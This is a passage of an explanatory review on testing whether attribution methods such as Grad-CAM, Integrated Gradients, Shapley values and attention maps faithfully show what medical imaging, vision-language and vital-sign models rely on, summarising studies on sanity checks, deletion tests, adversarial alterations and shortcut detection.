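Suppose a score is the smaller of two measurements, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), and the patient's values are 1 and 3, with both baselines at 0. Revealing *x*₁ first adds nothing, because *x*₂ is still 0, and revealing *x*₂ then adds 1. In the opposite order, *x*₁ adds the 1. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each measurement gets one half. Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller measurement all along the straight line from the baselines to the patient's values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

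Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when a change to the model leaves that input's contribution the same or larger. Calculating Shapley values requires *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. Most models cannot run with some inputs missing, and the proof doesn't settle how to calculate *v*(*S*) for them. Software commonly fills the gaps with values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent. It might combine one patient's systolic blood pressure of 85 with another's diastolic pressure of 95, which is physically impossible. The attribution would then depend partly on the model's output for a patient who could not exist.

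The number of sets also doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs give more than a million sets, so software for larger models usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Occlusion, Grad-CAM and attention maps

Occlusion measures how far the score falls when something covers part of the image:

attribution of a patch = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the patch covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The method is easy to understand, but it can miss evidence that appears twice. If a chest X-ray shows pneumonia in both lungs, covering either affected area alone may hardly change the score.

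Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. The last filtering layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each grid *A*ᵏ a weight αₖ and add the grids together:

αₖ = average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ over the cells of the grid

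map = ReLU(Σ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the map shows only the regions whose patterns, on balance, raise the score for the chosen category. Suppose a cell has a value of 2 on a grid with a weight of 0.6, and a value of 3 on another grid with a weight of −0.2. Its total is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so it is highlighted. A cell with a negative total stays blank, so the map doesn't show a radiologist the evidence against the disease.

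The grids in Selvaraju and colleagues' networks had 14 cells on each side. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres across, which is wider than many lung nodules. The smooth colours on the screen come from stretching this grid over the X-ray.

Attention maps apply to transformers, the kind of network behind language models and many newer image models. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as image patches or hours of a patient's record. In each layer, attention weights set how much information each piece takes from the others. A method called attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their weights:

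*R* = ½(*A*₁ + *I*) × ½(*A*₂ + *I*) × … × ½(*A*_L + *I*)

Each *A* is one layer's table of attention weights, and *I* represents the information that each piece keeps from the layer before. The result estimates where information flowed, but later layers may leave much of it unused. Sarpong and Commey also cite work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction. A newer variant multiplies the weights by their gradients, so that attention counts only if it affects the score. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes this variant in its tests on hospital records.

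### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used to make its prediction, and plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect to see. A heat map can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has learned to recognise a marker that one hospital puts on X-rays from intensive care, where pneumonia is common. The heat map highlights any conspicuous structure, whether or not the classifier used it, and on this X-ray that is a hazy patch in the lung. The radiologist sees a sensible explanation and accepts the classifier's finding of pneumonia. The map is plausible but unfaithful, so the radiologist has no warning that the classifier may fail at a hospital that doesn't use the marker.

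Selvaraju and colleagues subtly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "dog" and "cat" probabilities of practically zero. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers count this as robustness. It also means that a well-placed map for "pneumonia" is no evidence that the model gives pneumonia a high probability.

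The same paper gives an example of a map that is faithful but implausible. The researchers trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it scored 82% on test images. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. A reviewer who expected the map to highlight a stethoscope would have marked it as wrong, but the map had correctly revealed a shortcut. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test.

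### Comparing the map with a clinician's outline

To test a map against a clinician's judgement, researchers ask the clinician to outline the disease and then measure the overlap. A common measure is intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the outline covers 100 squares, the brightest part of the map covers 80, and they share 70, the result is 70/110, or 0.64. A simpler test, the pointing game, checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. This can happen by chance, since a random point would fall inside an outline that covers 30% of the image 30% of the time.

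A high score on an overlap test shows that the map is plausible, but a low score could mean either that the map is wrong or that it correctly shows the model using something outside the outline. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car partly from the road. The test would penalise a map for highlighting the road, even if the network relied on it.

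### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs no outline. They made a map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, working back from the output until nothing the network had learned remained. At each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original.

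In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps hardly changed. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained model.

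The signs of Integrated Gradients' attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as randomisation began, but people could still make out the bird in the map. This is because the method multiplies the slopes by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the slopes are random. A clinician who judged such a map by eye could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

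A pass shows only that the map depends on what the model learned, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. A failure is strong evidence against a method, but perhaps not as strong as it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. When a picture contains only one object, a map from a random network may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

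### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced a test that checks whether the pixels a map ranks highest affect the model's output. In the deletion version, a program removes pixels from the most important to the least and records the model's probability as it goes. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. A random order gives a useful comparison, as in this invented example:

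| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

In the insertion version, the program starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

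A program can't truly remove a pixel, so it has to replace it with something else, often black or grey, and the model may react to the replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier can mistake an oval piece of an image on a plain background for a balloon, so they use blurring for insertion.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how badly blacking out parts of an image can distort tests of attribution methods. When they blacked out patches of photographs, a standard convolutional network began to classify the images as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first.

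They then compared four rankings of the patches: one from the network itself, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from a different kind of network, and one at random. Removing the top-ranked patches changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. They repeated the test with a transformer, which can leave out the removed patches instead of having them painted black. Removing the patches ranked highest by the model's own explanation changed its answers most, while removing those ranked highest at random had little effect.

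A steep deletion curve therefore does not show that the highlighted pixels mattered unless removing other pixels has a much smaller effect. A shallow curve could mean that the map is wrong, or that the remaining pixels contain the same evidence. Which method scores best also depends on whether the test uses deletion or insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the altered images stay close to the original, but Jain and colleagues' results suggest that even a few black patches can disrupt a convolutional network's predictions.

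One remedy is to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The gaps should no longer be unfamiliar to the new model, because it was trained on images that contain them. A large fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the missing pixels held useful information.

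But a faithful map can fail the retraining test. Suppose a map correctly shows that a pneumonia classifier used the intensive-care marker. A new model trained on the same films without the marker might learn to recognise pneumonia from the lungs instead and be just as accurate. The map would then fail the test even though it was right about the original model.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

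DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, used a related pair of measures. If *m*(*x*) is the model's probability for its original answer and *r* is the evidence that the explanation highlights, then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90 based on a patient's notes. Removing the sentence highlighted by the explanation lowers this to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only that sentence gives 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness suggests that the explanation included the evidence the prediction depended on. Low sufficiency, which is the better result, suggests that this evidence was enough by itself.

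If both measures are low, the highlighted sentence was enough, but the rest of the notes contained similar evidence. If both are high, the model needed that sentence and something else that the explanation left out. Like deletion, both measures depend on how the model reacts to incomplete input. Fan and colleagues therefore also score randomly chosen features as a baseline that any useful method should beat.

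The scores are also easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested classifiers that read reports of clinical trials and judge whether a treatment had an effect. The researchers added a program that detects when the test has removed words, and changed the model's output only in those cases. Comprehensiveness for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the original reports stayed at 58.2 out of 100. A high comprehensiveness score alone therefore does not show that a model's explanations are faithful.

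### Retraining the model and disturbing the input

To test repeatability, researchers train the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights, then compare the maps for one image. Training can produce different weights that give identical outputs for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the attributions should then be identical too, and show that some popular methods break this rule.

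Retrained models rarely match so exactly. Two models with the same accuracy may rely on different signs, one on haziness and the other on the intensive-care marker, and faithful maps should then differ. Inconsistent maps therefore show that an explanation of one model may not apply to its replacement, but they don't show whether the method or the models caused the difference. Consistent maps are reassuring only if the method has also passed the randomisation test, since an edge detector would give the same map for every model.

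Stability tests make a small change to the image instead, such as adding faint noise. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attributions φ for any input *y* within a small distance *r* of the original:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)‖, over all *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

The risk score min(1, *x*) shows how a method can fail a stability test. If the measurement *x* rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the score rises only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0. The Integrated Gradients attribution, with a baseline of 0, rises only from 0.99 to 1. When a method fails as the gradient does here, noise too faint for a radiologist to notice could change the explanation without changing the diagnosis. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that drew the same map for every patient would also pass.

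### Planting the answer

These tests don't always agree. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which the method that ranked highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranked lowest on another. The underlying problem is that nobody knows which evidence the model used, so there is no correct map to compare a method's map with.

Researchers can get around this by planting a cue in the training data. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe inserting words that give away the label, confirming that the trained model relies on them, and checking whether the method ranks them near the top. For chest X-rays, a developer could stamp a small mark on most of the pneumonia films before training, then confirm that the model's score falls when the mark is absent. If the heat map doesn't highlight the mark, the method has failed, because the model is known to use it. If the map does highlight it, the method can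 at least find a small mark with sharp edges. That may be much easier than finding a faint difference in exposure between two hospitals' scanners, which a model could also use as a shortcut.

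## Do heat maps on medical images show what the model used?

Researchers developed most of these tests on everyday photographs. Heat maps have often failed them on X-rays and MRI scans, but have also helped researchers find shortcuts in models.

### Eight methods and four criteria

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first broad comparisons of heat-map methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to recognise a collapsed lung in one set of chest X-rays and pneumonia in another, about 25,500 X-rays in all, and made heat maps with eight methods.

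Arun and colleagues judged each method on four criteria. First, its maps had to match the outlines of the disease better than a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the outlines in the training and validation films. Second, its maps had to change when random numbers replaced the network's weights. Third, they had to look alike when the researchers trained the same kind of network twice (repeatability). Fourth, they had to look alike when the researchers trained two different kinds of network (reproducibility). The table, compiled from the detailed results they published, shows which criteria each method met.

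| Method | Beats the fixed map | Changes with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
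| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

SmoothGrad smooths a gradient map by adding noise to the image, and XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels. No method met all four criteria on either set of films.

The first column matters most to a radiologist who wants to know where the disease is. Seven of the eight methods did no better than a fixed map drawn without looking at the patient's film. The exception was XRAI. On a scale where 1 means that the map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one, XRAI scored 0.224 for collapsed lungs, the fixed map scored 0.142, and a network trained directly on the outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the fixed map 0.465 and the network 0.596.

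XRAI nevertheless failed the randomisation test on both sets of films, as did Integrated Gradients. After random numbers replaced every weight in the network, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than the maps of two different patients usually resemble each other. This is probably because XRAI takes the borders of its regions from the image, regardless of what the network has learned. A map can therefore mark the right part of the lung but reveal little about what the model used.

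Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test here but failed it when Adebayo and colleagues used photographs, which is another sign that the result depends on the images.

Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to show where a disease is should train a network to locate it. This gives better outlines, but somebody must first outline the disease on the training images, and the new network doesn't explain why the classifier flagged the film. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring maps against outlines can penalise a correct map. For example, a map may correctly show that the classifier used a chest tube, which suggests that a doctor has already treated a collapsed lung, but much of the tube may lie outside the outline.

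### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Radiologists don't draw identical outlines of the same finding, so a fair test of heat maps has to allow for their disagreement. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten findings on X-rays from the CheXpert collection, then had three others outline the same findings. The researchers scored seven heat-map methods and the second group of radiologists against the first group's outlines.

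Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods but was worse than the radiologists. On average, its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap with the outline was 76% lower than the radiologists' and its brightest point was inside the outline 66% less often.

Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular, and its coarse grid probably explains much of this. Unfortunately, radiologists are also likely to overlook small lesions. Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outline better than the second group of radiologists did for atelectasis and consolidation, which tend to have vague borders. Its maps were also somewhat more accurate when the classifier was more confident.

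The result for tubes, wires and other devices is the hardest to interpret. The classifier was excellent at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on a device only 36% of the time, compared with more than 90% for radiologists. The map may have been wrong, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier recognised devices from something that tends to accompany them, such as the position of a very sick patient. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

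*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (November 2026), a mammography study, uses a check that could help to tell whether the map or the classifier is at fault. It replaces the lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue and measures how far the classifier's score falls. It repeats this on up to five patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracts their average fall. Suppose the score falls by 1.2 when the lesion is replaced and by an average of 0.2 when the other patches are. The classifier clearly relies on the lesion, so a map that leaves the lesion blank is wrong. If both falls were 0.2, the map might be right to leave the lesion blank, and the classifier would be the problem.

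Many developers never ask clinicians to judge their maps. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of explanation methods in medical imaging, found that only 10 studies, or 8%, had people assess the explanations.

### Changing the diagnosis without changing the map

Doctors might reasonably expect a heat map to change when the model's diagnosis does. Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024) by subtly altering chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They designed some alterations to change the model's prediction but not the heat map, and others to do the reverse.

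The prediction–saliency correlation compares the size of the change in the prediction with the size of the change in the map when an image is altered. A value of 1 means the two changes rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. On the chest X-rays, none of the seven methods scored above 0.25 when the alterations targeted the prediction, or above 0.12 when they targeted the map.

When the researchers had full access to the model, they could change its predictions and its heat maps almost independently. For atelectasis, they reduced the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.02 or less, so the model ranked nearly every healthy film above the diseased ones. The maps' similarity to the originals stayed between 0.77 and 0.87, where 1 means identical. The researchers could also move the bright area of the map wherever they chose while keeping the AUROC at about 0.83.

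The simple classifier described earlier shows how this can happen. Its score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its gradient map is just a picture of the weights and is the same for every film. Suppose the inputs are 100,000 pixels, the average weight has a size of 0.004, and somebody changes each pixel's brightness by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by

100,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 4

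If the model's score started at 2, it is now −2, and the probability of disease has dropped from 88% to 12%. Each pixel has changed by only 1% of the range from black to white, and the heat map hasn't changed. Deep networks often behave similarly when pixels change this little.

The map in this example still accurately reflects the weights. It misleads only readers who assume that a familiar map means an unchanged diagnosis. A low correlation is therefore good evidence that a map can't be used to confirm a prediction, but weaker evidence that the map misidentifies the pixels the model is sensitive to.

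Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial company's research prototype without access to its internal workings. They reduced its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heat maps. Two radiologists then tried to identify the altered films in 270 pairs of chest X-rays, and less than 44.8% of their answers were correct. If their task was to pick the altered film from each pair, they would have done about as well by guessing.

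The study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show how often maps and predictions diverge in practice, because nobody tampers with ordinary hospital X-rays in this way. It also covers only methods that score parts of the image, and other kinds of explanation might do better.

### The ranking depends on the test

The studies by Arun, Saporta and Zhang and their colleagues all used convolutional networks, and the newest study is about three years old. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) tested seven heat-map methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It scored the maps with the deletion test.

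The four ways of removing a patch were to replace it with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or to leave it out of the transformer's calculation, which is called attention masking. Lower scores are better, and the first column gives the scores for removing patches in random order.

| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
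| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176, although its score hardly differs between the two methods. The score for random order changes because the black patches were darker than anything in the test scans and seem to have disrupted the model's predictions wherever they appeared. A developer who tried only black patches might have rejected a useful method.

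Which heat map method ranks first also depends on the method of removal, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (the gradient-weighted attention method) are so close that chance could explain their order. Whether a method beats random order matters more. Attention masking is the most convincing of the four tests because it doesn't show the model anything unfamiliar.

The result is fairly encouraging for Grad-CAM, since removing the patches it ranked highest did far more damage than removing patches at random. But the map has to be made for a particular diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three categories, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random removal. Plain attention maps aren't specific to any category, which accounts for part of Grad-CAM's advantage over them.

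Looking at the maps would not have revealed these differences. In the malignant case the researchers show, every method that explained a specific category highlighted the lesion, although their deletion scores differed widely.

The model was only moderately accurate. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly, had an average AUROC of 0.73 and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect what the model did, however good the model is. That is right in principle, but a better model might rely more on the lesion, and a different explanation method might then perform best. The test set was also small, with 116 scans.

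### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a typed question, such as "Is the heart enlarged?", and answers in words. Because these models are transformers, developers often present maps of their attention as the explanation for an answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested these maps on chest X-rays. It covered three versions of MedGemma, Google's small medical model, along with LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL and CheXagent, and compared them with two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps.

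The first tests compared the maps with radiologists' outlines. For the vision-language models, no method put more than 22% of its weight inside the outline. The figure for one of the ordinary classifiers was similar, at 21%. Even a useful map can put most of its weight outside the outline, because the outline may cover only a small part of the film.

A fairer test is whether a map matches its own outline better than a shuffled map would. Both classifiers clearly passed on every measure. For vision-language models, attention rollout did no better than shuffled maps, while gradient-weighted attention did reasonably well. The brightest point of the gradient-weighted map for one version of MedGemma was inside the outline 39.7% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the classifier. On a different set of films, however, the original MedGemma put 3.7% of its attention inside the box a radiologist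 had drawn around the disease. It put 4.2% inside the same box moved to one side, and 5.2% inside a box placed at random far away.

The stronger evidence comes from covering parts of the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches (64 for Qwen3-VL), covered them one at a time and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. They compared these shifts with the attention map. If the map were faithful, covering the patches with the most attention would shift the answer most, and the correlation would be close to 1. The correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17 for the MedGemma versions and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL.

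A negative correlation means that patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. But these values are close to zero, and on a second collection of films the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The attention map gave almost no information about which patches mattered, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model used the areas the map left dark.

LLaVA-RAD had a small positive correlation (0.14) between its attention map and the measured effect of covering each patch of the image, but this is weak evidence that the map shows what the model used. In earlier work by the same researchers, 99.1% of the model's answers stayed the same without the image. Covering patches therefore had almost no effect, so the attention map was being compared with values close to zero. A hospital that displayed this map would be showing doctors a supposed explanation for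 an answer that hardly depended on the film.

Consistent answers don't prove that a model used the image either. *PSF-Med* (2026), another paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan, examined models that change their answer when somebody rewords the question. When a model changed its answer, it had put 41% less attention on the correct region than when its answer stayed the same. But the MedGemma version that changed its answers least often had the most negative correlation in the later study, and up to 77.9% of its answers stayed the same without the image.

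The two ordinary classifiers passed on the same films, so the scoring can detect a map that is tied to the disease. If they had also failed, the radiologists' outlines or the scoring might have been to blame. Because they passed, the poor results for attention maps don't automatically apply to Grad-CAM on a conventional X-ray classifier.

But the contrast is incomplete. Sadanandan and Behzadan report no patch-covering result for the classifiers, so no model is known to pass the test that provides their strongest evidence against the attention maps. The classifier they tested passed the insertion test, but it scored only slightly better than random order (0.690 versus 0.666). This showed that its maps contained some real information, but not enough to establish that a radiologist could rely on one.

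A model can also use the right evidence without having a good heat map. CheXagent doesn't expose the attention needed to make one, so the researchers covered the area the radiologist had boxed, then compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the boxed area had a much larger effect in one collection of films, but in another the difference could easily have been due to chance.

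*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) similarly found that medical models' attention matched experts' markings less well on medical images than on everyday ones. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) used a different attribution method and had more encouraging results. In its examples, versions of MedGemma located the affected areas of the lungs more precisely than comparable general-purpose models, but for a tiny piece of metal, every model's map spread over much of the chest. The six models Sadanandan and Behzadan tested are all small, and much larger ones may behave differently.

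### Finding shortcuts

The best argument for heat maps is that they can show developers when a model relies on the wrong features. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt this kind of model to find out what it had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

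The 408 positive films in the training data came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The model could therefore predict the label from any visible difference between the two sources. It did very well on new films from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on films from Spanish hospitals.

That drop suggested a shortcut but didn't show what it was. The heat maps showed some possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows from published figures, the edges of the film and the shoulders.

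DeGrave and colleagues did not treat these maps as proof. They first checked other explanations for the drop in performance. Results at the new hospitals did not improve when they used simpler models, or when they counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative films to look positive, and positive films to look negative. It made the lungs more or less cloudy, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the borders of the films. The classifiers usually classified the redrawn films in the new category.

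This showed that the markers could distinguish the two sources, but not how much the classifiers relied on them. To test that, the researchers swapped the side markers between positive and negative films. A marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative films lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, an essential control because any pasted patch might disturb a classifier. The predicted odds also rose when the researchers moved the shoulder region to the top edge of the film.

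The heat maps were valuable here because they suggested which experiments to run. The researchers could look for a pattern across many films and then test it, so a wrong map would have led only to a failed experiment. A radiologist with one patient's map can't do either. If the map highlighted the side marker, the radiologist would have good reason to distrust the model's flag, but a highlighted lung would not show that the model had ignored the marker.

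Some heat-map methods can miss shortcuts that others show. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the Grad-CAM maps for a later set of models mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same models also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, which are possible shortcuts that a developer using only Grad-CAM might have missed. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that searching for shortcuts this way is also slow, because experts have to look through many maps. It proposes editing X-rays to test for shortcuts directly, much as DeGrave and colleagues did by hand.

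Some shortcuts can't be recognised by looking at a heat map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which models predicted a patient's race from medical images where experts saw no sign of it. If a classifier used such a signal, its heat map might highlight ordinary anatomy and look sensible. Testing at another hospital may not help either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in X-rays from new hospitals, so a model that used sex as a shortcut could keep its accuracy there. The 2025 paper instead compares the maps from a classifier for Alzheimer's disease with maps for predicting sex or race from the same brain scans. A close match suggests that the disease classifier is using the same signal, even if nobody can see what that signal is.

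## Can attributions for vital-sign models be trusted?

Vital-sign models predict deterioration or disease from measurements over time, and their attributions are harder to check than a heat map on an X-ray. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and see whether anything is there. A nurse who reads that "heart rate at 3 a.m." contributed most to an alert can see that the heart rate was 118, but not whether that reading was a sign of deterioration or disease.

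### What makes patient records harder than images

Vital signs are correlated. When a patient bleeds, blood pressure falls and heart rate rises. The record also usually includes systolic, diastolic and mean pressure, which are nearly the same measurement. A model can rely on any of these signs, and the attribution method has to divide importance among them somehow.

Many of the values are also not real readings. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, predicted deaths partly from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours of intensive care. When an hour has no reading, their software repeats the last one or, if there is no earlier reading, inserts a "normal" value, such as a heart rate of 86. It also adds a flag showing whether each value was measured, but an attribution can still give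 weight to a filled-in heart rate.

Their Integrated Gradients baseline is a record of zeros, which they describe as the absence of measurements. Because they standardised the numbers, zero also means an average heart rate, which always gets an attribution of zero, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline.

Treatment can change both the readings and the label. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) studies a model that predicts circulatory failure, defined as high lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) together with either low blood pressure or any drug that supports the circulation. A patient on noradrenaline meets this definition as soon as lactate passes the limit, even if their blood pressure is normal. The drug is therefore a useful predictor, and a faithful explanation would give it a high score,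 but that score would mainly show that a doctor had already noticed the problem.

Finally, an image classifier makes one prediction per image, while this model makes a new one every five minutes for up to a week. With 231 variables and 2,016 time steps, a full record has 465,696 values. Nine of the 14 methods that Yadav and Subbian tested score every value for each prediction, so each of these methods produces nearly 940 million scores for a single week-long stay. There is no agreed way to combine the scores.

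### One alarm with two sufficient reasons

Suppose an alarm outputs 1 if heart rate is high or blood pressure is low, and 0 otherwise. A patient has both. Three reasonable methods give three different explanations:

| Method | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one measurement (ablation) | 0 | 0 | Would the alarm stop if only this measurement became normal? |
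| Add one measurement to a normal baseline | 1 | 1 | Would this measurement set off the alarm by itself? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this measurement add, averaged over both orders? |

Ablation scores each abnormal measurement 0 because when one is removed, the other keeps the alarm on. Adding either one to a normal patient turns the alarm on, so each scores 1 by that method. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the measurements can be added. Whichever comes first scores 1 and the other scores 0, so each averages 0.5.

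All three answers are correct, but a nurse could easily misread them. The ablation scores make it look as if the alarm went off for no reason. The scores of 1 add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1.

Shapley values avoid both problems but depend on how many versions of a measurement the developer includes. Suppose the alarm also checks mean blood pressure, which is low whenever systolic pressure is. The alarm behaves exactly as before, but heart rate's share falls from a half to a third because blood pressure now counts as two of the three inputs. Scoring the two pressures as a group would restore the original split.

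None of these numbers identifies the cause of the illness. If the patient is bleeding, blood loss has lowered their blood pressure and their heart has sped up to compensate. The alarm has no input for bleeding, so no attribution method can attribute the alarm to it. A doctor who treated the top-ranked measurement by slowing the heart could make the patient worse.

### Maps that change within five minutes

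Yadav and Subbian's model was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.97. They chose two patients who had each spent a full week in intensive care and had several periods of circulatory failure. For each patient, they compared the maps for two predictions made five minutes apart during a period of failure.

With the gradient, Shapley-based and removal methods, the maps changed sharply between the two predictions. A patient already in circulatory failure seldom changes that much in five minutes. Some of the change may have occurred because the gradient and Shapley-based methods assigned most of the importance to the latest readings, so the highlighted column would move forward with every prediction. Such a map is faithful if the model does rely on the latest readings, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know how the patient's condition was developing beforehand.

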